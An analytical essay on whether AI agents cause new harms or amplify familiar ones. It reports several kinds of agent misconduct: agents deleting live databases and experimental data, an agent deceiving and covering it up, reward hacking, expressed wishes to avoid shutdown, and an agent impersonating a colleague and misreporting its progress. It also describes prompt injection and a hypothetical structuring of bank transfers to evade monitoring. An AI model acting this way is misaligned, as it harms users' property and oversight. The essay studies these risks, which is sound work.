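# Whether AI agents cause new kinds of harm or amplify familiar ones

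## AI agents, lists of risks and what the word "harm" covers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions through tools, with limited human direction. As agents came into wide use in 2025 and 2026, researchers, companies and governments listed their risks. Many of these lists present the risks as new. Critics reply that most of them are known problems of AI, such as misuse, bias, loss of privacy and error, and that agents make these problems larger or more frequent.

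A hypothetical case illustrates the disagreement. An administrator at a small hotel-booking firm wants to empty a test database and asks a chatbot for the right command. The chatbot gives a command that would erase the live database, which holds the customer records. The administrator may notice the mistake or may run the command. Now suppose the firm has instead connected the same language model to its servers as an agent and told it to empty the test database itself. The agent produces the same wrong command and runs it without anyone reading it, and the customer records are lost. A careless administrator would have caused the same loss. The difference is that with the agent, nobody had to read the command and miss the error.

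Real events have come close to this. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer profiles. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) relays founder Jer Crane's account that the agent, a Cursor product running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found an access token in an unrelated file and then deleted the database and its backups. In October an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

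### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent also has tools, which are functions it can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself, such as a mailbox, a file system or a trading account. Stein (2026) explains in *How are AI agents used?* that a plain language model can draft a letter or recommend a share, while an agent can send the letter or buy the share itself.

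Beyond that, definitions differ. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, using four criteria rather than choosing one of the many existing definitions. The system must do most of a task on its own, though it may turn to a person for critical decisions. It must break a broad goal into steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change its surroundings, which meant having write access to a computer. It must also handle loosely worded requests across a range of related tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, is stricter about oversight. Its glossary describes agents as pursuing goals with "little to no human oversight". An agent that asks permission before every deletion could meet the Index's criteria but not the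 glossary's definition, so two lists of "agent risks" may not cover the same systems.

Chatbots and agents also aren't always separate products. Of the 30 systems that Staufer and colleagues indexed, 12 are chat applications with tools attached, five work mainly through a web browser or directly on a device, and 13 automate business processes. The same model can be a chatbot for one user and an agent for another, depending on which tools each has switched on. ChatGPT, for example, can open someone's Google Drive only if that person has switched on the tool for it.

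Judging by their tools, AI agents in 2026 mostly do software work. Stein collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the leading standard for connecting agents to outside programs. Software and IT tools made up 67% of the collection and 90% of the downloads. Stein also separated tools that only read or analyse from tools that act, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. The acting tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over those 16 months, though downloads don't show how often agents actually called a tool. Most acting tools serve medium-stakes jobs like editing files. Tools for financial transactions carry higher stakes, and their number is growing fast.

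### What a list of risks is for

A risk taxonomy is an ordered list of risk categories with definitions. So many exist for AI that researchers at MIT collect them in a database, the AI Risk Repository. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes the basic purpose of these taxonomies as identifying possible harms so that people can assess and tackle them in real systems.

For the booking firm, that would mean doing an impact assessment before connecting the agent. Somebody would go through the list and ask whether each entry could happen at the firm, how likely it is and who would suffer. Testers can also turn an entry into a trial. For example, they could put a test database next to a dummy "live" one, ask the agent to clean up, and see what it deletes.

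A list of risks can also point to safeguards. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, 2026) pairs ten hazards of agents with ten principles. It recommends limiting permissions to the task, so that agents don't acquire or use powers they don't need. It also recommends kill switches and a way to roll back actions, in case nobody can otherwise stop or reverse them, and a person's approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, which might otherwise go without proper review. Any of these safeguards might have saved the booking firm's records. The companion report leaves out risks that agents inherit from their underlying models, unless the agentic setting worsens or transforms them. Its table of hazards can therefore include both new risks and aggravated old ones, but it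 does not mark which is which.

Other lists record incidents that have already happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classifies the deletion as harm to property and to the communities relying on the service. The AI Incident Database, a separate register, gathers press coverage of the same event. Registers can only count what they have a category for. If one files the PocketOS deletion under "property" and another under "excessive permissions", their totals will measure different things.

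Regulation also depends on categories. AI developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice, a companion to its AI Act, commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. That commitment has little effect unless "serious incident" is defined.

### What counts as harm

Harm is the damage itself, suffered by a person, a group, an organisation or the environment. In the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), the harms that make an event an "AI incident" include damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of certain legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Where the harm is only potential, the OECD uses the term "AI hazard". In the booking firm's case, the hazard began when the firm gave the agent access to live data and became an incident when the records disappeared.

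Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should cover social harms such as bias, surveillance and economic loss as well as large-scale terrorism or war, while some researchers in the field focus only on catastrophes. The broader definition matters for agents because most of the damage reported so far is more ordinary, such as lost files, deleted bookings, lost money and leaked data, and a definition limited to catastrophes would exclude it.

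But many entries on lists of agent risks are not harms in this sense. One hazard in the Singapore table is that nobody records an agent's actions, which makes them hard to investigate. A missing log hurts no one by itself, but it makes other problems worse. Another entry groups "cascading failures" with "aggregate harms", although a cascade is a way of going wrong and an aggregate harm is what people suffer from it. Such entries are appropriate in a table of hazards, since a hazard is only something that could lead to harm, but counting them doesn't give the number of new harms.

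### From risk source to harm

Risk managers already have a way to separate these things. In ISO 31000, the international standards body ISO (2018) describes risk in terms of sources, events, consequences and likelihood. The European Union Agency for Railways repeats the definition for railway safety in *Risk*, so the scheme is not specific to computers.

For AI agents the chain has three links:

- A **risk source** is the property, component or circumstance from which a harm can start, such as access to a payment system. By ISO's definition, a source may act alone or in combination with others.
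- A **failure mode** is the way in which the system goes wrong between the risk source and the harm. It is narrower than ISO's "event", which can be any change of circumstances.
- The **harm** is the damage at the end.

Two risk sources combine at the booking firm: the model sometimes makes mistakes, and the firm has given it the power to delete live data. The failure mode is that the agent treats the live database as the test copy and runs the deletion unchecked. The harm is that guests arrive to find they have no room, hotels lose income, and the firm pays for the repair and perhaps loses clients.

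| Link | Chatbot, with a careless administrator | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | The model makes mistakes, and the administrator, who can delete live data, trusts its answers | The model makes mistakes, and can itself delete live data |
| Failure mode | The model writes a wrong command, and the administrator runs it unread | The model writes a wrong command, and the agent runs it |
| Harm | Lost records, guests without rooms, lost income | Lost records, guests without rooms, lost income |

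The risk sources, the failure mode and the harm can vary independently. If the firm had a fresh backup on a separate system, the risk sources and the failure mode would be the same, but the harm would shrink to an hour's delay. At PocketOS the deletion also took the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Different chains can also lead to the same harm. A fire in the server room or a dismissed employee with a working password could destroy the same records, with the same effect on the guests in the lobby.

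The phrase "new risk" may mean a new source (software that has the power to delete), a new failure mode (a wrong command that runs before anyone reads it) or a new harm (a kind of damage that nobody suffered before). The bottom row of the table is the same on both sides because the example was built that way, so it isn't evidence about other cases.

Published work on agents often doesn't say which link it means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a heading about "novel reliability risks", but under it argues mainly that agents' failures can do *more* harm because people have fewer chances to step in. Stein writes in one place that agents create new risks beyond those of plain language models, and in another that they amplify the risks of misuse, misalignment and mistakes. These statements contradict each other only if they are about the same link.

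### New compared with what

Whether a harm counts as new also depends on the baseline, meaning the earlier technology with which one compares agents. Lists of risks do not always specify their baseline.

Compared with a chatbot, the booking firm's agent is new in that no person reads the wrong command before it reaches the database. Ordinary software also runs without that check. A scheduled clean-up script with a mistyped path can wipe a live database with nobody watching. The agent differs from such a script in that it composed the destructive command during the task, rather than running one a programmer had written in advance.

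A predictive AI system outputs a score or a label. It might wrongly mark active customers as lapsed, and an automatic job might then delete their records. But the system can only pick from labels its designers chose, whereas an agent can put together a sequence of actions that nobody listed beforehand.

The harms AI agents cause seem much less new when the agents are compared with human employees, who also delete the wrong database, often without a colleague checking the command first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that human professionals make mistakes, but says AI failures differ because they are unfamiliar, can happen at scale and are hard to predict, and because users tend to trust confident-sounding output. According to Stein, agents can create and carry out new trading strategies faster and more cheaply than human traders, and more adaptively than conventional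 trading software. Speed therefore distinguishes agents from human traders much more than from other software.

The baseline for comparison can also move. In debates about models that anyone can download, analysts ask about "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up over successive releases, even when each one looks acceptable. Similarly, someone who compares each year's agents only with the previous year's will find almost nothing new, even if agents have come to differ greatly from chatbots or scripts.

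There are four possible answers to the question of what agents add. The first is that they cause new harms, meaning harms absent from whatever baseline the speaker has in mind. The second is that they amplify harms already known from that baseline, making them more likely, more severe, more widespread or harder to stop. The third is that they do both, in which case someone has to sort the lists of risks entry by entry. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) lean towards this answer in *The AI Agent Index*, where they write that agents inherit false output, bias and data leaks from their underlying models and also present new risks that stem from agentic properties such as long-term planning. The fourth is that the risk sources and failure modes are new, but the harms they lead to are familiar.

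## The case that agents bring new harms

The claim that agents would bring new harms predates most of today's agents. Later authors cite *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* for this view. In that paper, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) urged researchers who study fairness and accountability in algorithms to anticipate harms as well as document them afterwards. They expected more agentic systems to repeat existing harms and also cause new ones.

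### Four properties of agentic systems

Chan and colleagues did not draw a line between agents and other software. They described four properties that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification** is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without its operators or designers spelling out how.
- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between.
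- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or makes predictions over a long period.

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them, follows up the bibliographies and writes the review. A more agentic system does all of this once it is given the topic. Its user no longer needs to say which papers are relevant, and may not be able to.

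Chan and colleagues linked some of these properties to particular harms. They connected goal-directedness to reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, an AI system left the track and circled forever because it could earn a high score that way without finishing the race. Similar behavior in finance or health care could be very damaging. Long-term planning can give a system an incentive to change the people it serves. A recommender system that pursues long-term engagement may do better by shifting its users' preferences than by satisfying them.

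Directness of impact can contribute to what Chan and colleagues call collective disempowerment. If a system can handle important work with little intervention, people will hand over more of it, perhaps even decisions on taxation. They may then struggle to control these systems or understand their decisions. Chan and colleagues treat underspecification mainly as a commercial attraction, because a system that is free to find its own method may find a better one than any person would have, as the Go program AlphaGo did with a move that baffled onlookers. Such a system may also find a worse method.

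Several of these harms had already happened without anything we would now call an agent. Chan and colleagues' example of a slow, widespread harm is a rent-setting algorithm that may have raised housing costs across the United States. They also expected agents to "exacerbate" the concentration of power among software developers, technology executives and investors, which would amplify an existing harm. Their best candidate for a new harm is that people in general could lose power to systems that no group controls, whereas in most earlier shifts one group lost power to another. They stressed that this would result from human decisions and was not inevitable, and they had no actual case of it to describe.

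Chan and colleagues also left room for harms that nobody had identified yet. One warning sign they cited was an experiment in which further training by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards) made a language model more likely to express a wish to gain wealth or avoid being shut down. They cautioned that expressing such a wish is different from acting on it. The possibility of unidentified harms is hard to test because it is compatible with any list of known harms. It is a reason to keep watching for new harms, but it can't show that any exist.

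### How later authors made the claim

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) includes a section titled "Agentic LLMs Pose Novel Risks". The paper argues that a chatbot's risks are limited because it only reacts, while an agent plans and acts to carry out its task.

They gave five features of agents as reasons for concern. The first is that agents may go on learning. Many designs let an agent save knowledge and skills to an external memory and use them later, so its behaviour can change after testing, and it is unclear how to ensure that the learning doesn't undo its safety training. I think this is the least familiar of the five. A spam filter also keeps learning after its release, but it only gets better or worse at sorting mail, whereas an agent that stores new skills could start doing things that nobody tested.

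The second feature is that instructions in ordinary language leave things out, especially what should stay unchanged. Third, pursuing a goal can encourage deception and power-seeking. Fourth, agents are hard to oversee because they work in many settings with little supervision, and a misaligned agent might try to evade monitoring. Fifth, tools widen the range of things an agent can affect.

Anwar and colleagues mostly use "novel" to describe problems for safety research and new failure modes. They say less about new kinds of damage. They say that tools both amplify the consequences of an agent's failures and make new kinds of failure possible. Incomplete instructions were already a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, where researchers had long studied unwanted side effects.

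In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) expects agents to inherit the familiar problems of language models, as Casper and colleagues do, but adds that agents pose "new, and potentially more concerning, risks" because their actions can directly affect people's rights and interests. Kolt says that some of the harms have already materialised, and cites studies in which agents hacked websites on their own. Those studies are good evidence of what agents can do, but not that agents have already harmed anyone.

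In the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues give much the same reason, writing that acting in the world "in open-ended pursuit of goals presents new risks". For example, chatbots often cause harm when a person uses their output, such as by deploying malicious code, while an agent can hack a website itself. Casper and colleagues used the same example in the previous edition and attributed the new risks specifically to the four properties from 2023.

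These publications aren't fully independent of one another, so their agreement shouldn't count for much by itself. Kolt helped write both editions of the Index, Yawen Duan worked on both the 2023 paper and the latest Index, and all the later works cite the 2023 paper. The case depends on three arguments, which these authors and others make in different combinations.

### Harm with no person in between

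One argument is that an agent can do damage without anyone acting on its output. It goes roughly like this:

1. A chatbot produces text, and most of the damage that text can do requires a person to act on it.
2. That person is a safeguard, who may notice a mistake, lack the skill to go on or think better of it.
3. An agent takes the action itself.
4. So agents can cause damage that this person would have prevented.

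The first step is qualified with "most" because some chatbot text is harmful without anyone acting on it, such as text that insults the user or reveals a stranger's medical history. But the step holds for a great deal of misuse. In Kolt's example, a chatbot can explain how to run a phishing campaign, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money, while an agent can run the campaign.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes two effects of taking people out of a task. An agent may take several consequential actions quickly before anyone notices. The user's own expertise also no longer limits what they can do, which matters most when they want to do something terrible and don't know how. Someone with no scientific training might use a sufficiently capable agent to develop a chemical or biological weapon. Such agents could let many more people cause a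 familiar kind of harm.

There was also some evidence that models' safety training did not carry over from writing text to taking actions. *AgentAlign* (2025) compares two sets of harmful requests, one asking for text and the other asking an agent to carry out a task in several steps. Gemini-2.0-flash-exp and GPT-4o-mini refused around 90% or more of the text requests but less than 20% of the agentic ones. The two sets contain different requests, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of agency, and both models are now long out of date. *AgentAlign* attributes the gap to a lack of safety training for agentic tasks. If that is right, developers can close the gap by adding that training.

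The argument from direct action works well when agents are compared with chatbots, but much less well when they are compared with other software, which was acting directly decades before language models could use tools. Trading programs buy and sell shares without asking anyone, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues themselves cite the feedback loops between such programs in the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes. Industrial control software opens valves and starts motors. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disabled thousands of machines on the early internet with nobody directing it.

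Defenders of the claim reply that none of this software decided for itself how to carry out open-ended instructions. Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but not agents, because they work strictly within the factory and affect only what they are supposed to affect. They make a similar point about automated decision-making, such as software that decides on benefits or bail. They accept that many of its harms will recur with agents, but an agent is given a task without being told how to do it.

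In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) concede that automated action is "not new", citing smart contracts, programs that carry out a transaction once preset conditions are met. They think agents raise new concerns because generative models make them more adaptable, complex and unpredictable.

I find this reply convincing up to a point. The Morris worm could break into a computer only by the methods its author had written into it, whereas an agent today can look for another method when one fails. But accepting the reply means dropping the idea that direct action is what makes agents new. Plenty of software acts directly, and the new feature is the combination of direct action with a free choice of method. That is closer to the 2023 account, which stresses combinations of properties, than to the Index's short contrast between chatbots and agents. The reply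 also supports a new failure mode more than a new harm, since the share price falls or the machine stops working whether an agent or older software is the cause.

### Harmless steps and harmful sequences

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University held a meeting of more than 45 AI researchers and practitioners in San Francisco. In their paper on the meeting, François and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety were developed for systems that only generate text or images. These approaches can check one answer at a time, but when an agent takes many actions in a row, every action may pass the check while the sequence does harm.

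The examples vary in seriousness. Booking a hotel and a cab is an ordinary errand, but it could endanger the traveller if the hotel is in an unsafe neighbourhood and they arrive late at night. The steps in making a drug may each be innocent, but in the right order they produce something illegal.

The most detailed example is a banking agent that can look up balances, save payment details as templates, and set up automatic payments within the usual limits. By looking up balances, the agent could learn when money moves through the account. It could then prepare several small payments and time them for when monitoring is lightest. For example, it could schedule three rapid transfers of $9,999 at three in the morning instead of a single $30,000 transfer that the bank would flag.

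Part of the difficulty is the number of possible sequences. An agent with 20 tools that takes ten steps could call its tools in 20<sup>10</sup> different sequences, or about ten trillion. A programmer can test the one order a script will follow, but an agent chooses its order as it works. François and colleagues therefore want safeguards that track what an agent has already done and judge the combination of actions as well as each new one.

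The banking example is less novel than it may appear. People have long split large sums into small ones to avoid attention, and US law treats doing so to evade reporting rules as a crime called "structuring". Banks also look for suspicious patterns across transactions, so they are not quite as defenceless as they are in the example. A chatbot's user can do something similar with information by asking a series of innocent questions and combining the answers.

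In each of those older cases, though, a person assembles the sequence and knows what it is for, whereas with an agent, nobody may. The user sees the request and the result, the bank sees separate payments, and a filter checks one action at a time. This changes how harm can come about and weakens any safeguard that depends on somebody noticing what the steps do together.

Still, François and colleagues present the scenario as a possibility and report no test in which an agent did this. They also don't say why the banking agent would move the money. If a thief told it to, this is theft with a new tool that saves the thief some work. If nobody told it to, they need to explain why an agent would choose to do harm by itself.

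### Means that nobody asked for

That further argument starts from underspecification. A user gives an agent a goal and leaves the method open, since working out the method is what the agent is for. The instruction can't mention everything the user cares about. Some methods that would achieve the goal do harm, and one of these may be the quickest or most effective. If the agent picks it, it causes harm that neither the user nor the developer wanted.

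Kolt illustrates this with an instruction borrowed from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. A user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platform the agent may use, which customers it may target or how it may market the products. The agent might turn a profit through practices its user would find unethical, since profit is much easier to measure than decent conduct. Kolt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that AI systems often reach an optimal solution by pushing whatever the instructions left out to an extreme.

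If the founder's account is right, the deletion at PocketOS fits this pattern in one respect, because nobody had told the agent to look for the access token it used.

Experiments also offer some support. Anwar and colleagues report a test in which an agent based on GPT-4 used deception to complete its task. It kept deceiving after learning that this was illegal, then tried to cover it up. In another test, agents playing text-based adventure games often made unethical choices that helped them score.

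Many safety tests give agents harmful requests and count how often the agents comply. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) is more relevant to the case for new harms because its tasks contain no malicious request. They put the agent under pressure to meet a performance target and test whether it breaks a constraint to do so. The benchmark can therefore detect harm that comes from the agent's choice of means rather than from a harmful instruction, which simpler tests of obedience cannot do.

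Tests in games and simulated offices can show that agents sometimes choose harmful means, but not how often they do so in products people use. That rate is much harder to estimate, partly because developers publish few safety results. Only four of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined came with agent-specific safety evaluations. According to the AI Agent Index website, the developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no third-party testing.

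I think this is the strongest of the three arguments because it identifies a real difference between agents and most older software. A trading program may lose a fortune, but it won't deceive a customer to recover the money unless somebody has programmed it to. The closest technical precedent is reward hacking, which researchers had seen in the boat-racing game CoastRunners well before language models became agents. But the boat could only steer around a game, while an agent with access to email, files and a bank account has far more ways to reach its goal, including ways that hurt people.

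The comparison with human employees gives the claim less support. Under pressure to meet sales targets set by management, staff at the US bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent), whose behaviour may diverge from the principal's goals. Chan and colleagues drew on this theory when they described their four properties, and Kolt calls the resulting problems "evergreen". An agent may know things that its principal doesn't, stretch its authority, serve somebody else's interests or pass the work on to others, and human agents did all of this long before AI agents existed.

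Kolt worries that the usual remedies may not work. A company can tie an employee's pay to good conduct, but a bonus won't influence a system that isn't motivated by money. Supervisors can review an employee's work but may not keep up with software that operates at superhuman speed and scale. Fines and social disapproval have no obvious equivalent for an AI agent. Kolt adds that many agent failures come from incompetence, which incentives wouldn't fix.

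So in this comparison the failure is old, but how well people can prevent or correct it differs. One could try to restore the old remedies by programming an agent to value resources of its own, so that it had something to lose. But Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an agent with its own interests would have conflicts of interest whenever it worked for someone else, which are the same conflicts that agency law tries to solve.

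## The case that agents amplify harms already known

People who describe agents as amplifiers argue that agents may not need their own category of harm, because the failures are old and only the means of preventing them are weaker. An agent is built around a language model of the kind that also runs chatbots, and it inherits that model's faults, such as false output, bias and data leaks. On this view, tools and autonomy add no new faults, but they change how often a fault turns into an action and how much damage it does before anyone stops it.

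Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, called the benefits and risks of agents "in many cases continuations" of those from other AI, though they also expected harm to arise in some new ways. Boinodiris and Parker, in *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI*, write for IBM that agentic AI "amplifies all the risks" of earlier AI because people are less involved, but they also mention new ethical risks.

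This view is useful in practice because a bank that already knows what errors its chatbot makes can ask what each one would do once the system can move money, instead of starting its list of risks again.

### Handing over control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh et al., 2025) argues that risk rises as users give up more control. It describes five levels of autonomy. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between paths that a programmer has laid out. At the third, it can also choose a tool and the inputs for it. At the fourth, it can also decide whether to carry on with another step, and at the fifth, it can write and run its own code.

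Mitchell and colleagues examined how rising levels of autonomy affect 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some risks are "inherent", because they come from the underlying model and exist at every level. Others are "amplified", because they grow with autonomy. In a third group, autonomy brings benefits as well as risks. The risk to accuracy is both inherent and amplified. At the lowest level, a model's error produces a wrong sentence. With tools, the same error may make the model pick the wrong tool, and over several steps one error may lead to the next. The paper rates risk as growing with autonomy for nine of the 14 values and rates the other five as mixed.

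Mitchell and colleagues based these judgments on reasoning and did not count harms at each level. Some of the reasoning is thin. For example, they say the risks of human-like behaviour grow with autonomy, but explain only why those risks exist at every level.

### What agents can reach

Stein's study of 177,436 agent tools provides data on how much agents can do, which is one part of the argument. Developers package these tools in small programs called MCP servers. Stein found 73,338 candidate servers on the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, then used a language model to filter out documentation and unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers.

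The model also classified each tool by whether it observes, reasons or acts, what kind of work it serves, and whether it operates in a narrow setting, such as one company's database, or an open one, such as the web. Human experts who checked samples agreed with 81% of the model's labels for whether a tool observes, reasons or acts, and 72% of its labels for setting. To estimate the stakes, Stein used a US survey in which employees rate how much their decisions affect others. A tool therefore counts as high-stakes if it serves a high-stakes occupation, even if the tool's own task is minor. The medical tools in the collection, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

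Stein argues that five shifts in these tools widen what agents can do and so amplify their risks:

| Shift | What Stein found |
|---|---|
| From observing or reasoning to acting | Acting tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads |
| From narrow settings to open ones | General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads |
| From low stakes to high stakes | Servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in just over a year |
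| From small-scale use to use across many tasks and places | Software work still dominates, and about half of downloads come from the United States |
| From tools written by people to tools written with AI | AI helped create 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026 |

Stein acknowledges that the study does not measure risk directly. More payment tools give agents more chances to lose somebody's money, but counting the tools doesn't show how often that happens. The evidence is thinnest for structural risks, which arise when many agents replace human activity across a market or a society. Agents might tie up emergency phone lines, or all withdraw money at once and cause a bank run. Stein calls such risks "mostly theoretical" and writes that they have not yet materialised.

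### Misuse, bias, privacy loss and error

Autonomy increases misuse partly because agents can do work that a criminal would otherwise have to do. Toner and colleagues expected agents to help less skilled people carry out cyberattacks, and to help skilled attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can react. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that content filters and refusals, the usual safeguards, work best against a single harmful request. They catch less when an agent spreads the harm over many steps.

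Someone other than the user can also take control of an agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. A chatbot that reads a web page with planted instructions may give its user a false summary, while an agent may give away the user's money. Stein reports that criminals have already manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. A web browser exposes an agent to more planted instructions, and a payment tool lets it act on them.

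Bias fits the argument less well. The proposed mechanism is that a biased sentence needs a reader to act on it, whereas an agent that screens job applicants turns the bias directly into decisions, possibly at every firm that uses the same model. Some evidence suggests that models show bias in decisions that they don't show in conversation. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) reports that language models showed little bias when researchers questioned them directly, but made markedly different decisions when they played characters of different backgrounds. Most of the characters coded as Asian stayed away from a protest, while most of those coded as Black or Native American joined it. Alexander, Li and Licamele (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, collected 506 everyday decisions in which such characters showed significant bias.

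But these "agents" are characters in simulated decisions, without the tools to carry a decision out. The experiments show that questioning a model can miss its bias, but not whether autonomy makes the bias worse. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) comes closer to an answer, with evidence that agents can do a task less well when given demographic personas irrelevant to it. Mitchell and colleagues themselves attribute unfair outcomes largely to the underlying model, at every level of autonomy. Their main exception is job loss, which they say becomes more likely the more a system resembles a worker.

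Agents can also amplify privacy loss. A chatbot may have only what its user types, but a useful assistant often needs access to the user's mailbox, calendar and contacts, and it can send what it finds there to other people. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) attributes the greater privacy risk to this live access. An assistant may also store years of personal history, which, as Toner and colleagues warn, hackers could steal or the company could sell.

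AI agents can leak information even when no one is attacking them. *Capable but Careless* (2026) gave everyday requests to 15 agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. It tested whether they respected contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow only where it suits the setting in which someone shared it. For example, a patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked information in more than half of their scenarios. Among agents that completed over 75% of their tasks, leak rates excluding refused requests ranged from 14% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

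The software around the model matters too. In the *AgentCIScope* (2026) tests, Claude Opus 5 leaked less in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, another agent program. Repeating the same tasks also produced new leaks, so an agent that runs an errand every week has repeated chances to leak. Because these rates cover only agents, we can't tell how much autonomy adds without a matching rate for people who do the same errands with a chatbot. The gap between models suggests that the amount depends heavily on the product.

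Errors grow because nobody reads each output before it takes effect, and because later steps build on earlier ones. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software, computer use and science. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it cleared the largest directory it could find. It finished the job, and the test scored the run as solved. But the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. If a chatbot had suggested the same deletion, somebody might have recognised the directory's name before deleting anything.

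*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger case. An agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

### The arithmetic of a missing reader

The same model can do more harm as an agent than as a chatbot, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model produces 1,000 commands or recommendations, and ten contain errors that would do harm if carried out. If a chatbot's users act on 5% of these errors and notice or ignore the rest, the average is 0.5 harmful acts, compared with ten for an agent that executes all its outputs.

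| Invented case | Harmful errors | Share carried out | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with careful users | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Chatbot with trusting users | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Agent whose user approves each action and catches half the errors | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Agent with no approval | 10 | 100% | 10 |

The agent without approval causes 20 times as many harmful acts as the chatbot with careful users, although the model is equally accurate in both cases. It causes only twice as many as the chatbot with trusting users. The amplification therefore depends on how well people were checking the chatbot's answers before, and removing people who already copied whatever it told them changes little.

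An agent fast enough to produce 10,000 outputs in the same period would cause 100 harmful acts. If a better model makes harmful errors in only 0.05% of 1,000 outputs, the number of harmful acts falls back to 0.5, so autonomy need not increase harm if reliability improves enough. The calculation also treats all harmful acts as equally bad, although their severity varies in practice.

### Errors over many steps

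The table treats outputs separately, but an agent's steps usually form a chain. If each step has a 99% chance of success, independent of the others, and every step must succeed, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. With 99.9% reliability per step, it would be about 90%. Wang and colleagues use the same formula, which gives an agent with 99% reliability per step less than an even chance of success at 69 steps, but they call it only a baseline.

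The formula treats the first error as fatal, but an agent can notice a mistake and repair it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of recovery with a simple model. At each step, a run that is on course has a 3% chance of going wrong, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps. If a run that has gone wrong also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do.

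Real agents often miss the opportunity to correct their mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that agents recovered in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. Coding agents benefited from feedback such as error messages, while agents operating a computer sometimes noticed the problem but stayed stuck. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, information that contradicted the error had appeared before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it.

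The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly, but Rahman and colleagues found that a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step had been wrong. One cause, discussed in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), is that a model's earlier mistakes stay in the history it works from. In a manual review of failures on three agent tests, between 20% and 48% appeared to fit this pattern.

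When errors cluster, successful runs become more common and bad ones get worse. Suppose an agent does 100 runs of 100 steps each, and 100 of the 10,000 steps are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 63 runs will contain at least one. If they all fall in the same ten runs, 90 runs are flawless and the others contain ten errors each on average. The average error rate is the same, but a firm that tries the agent a few times will probably see nothing wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a similar pattern in long tasks, where runs tend to either go well or go badly off course, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

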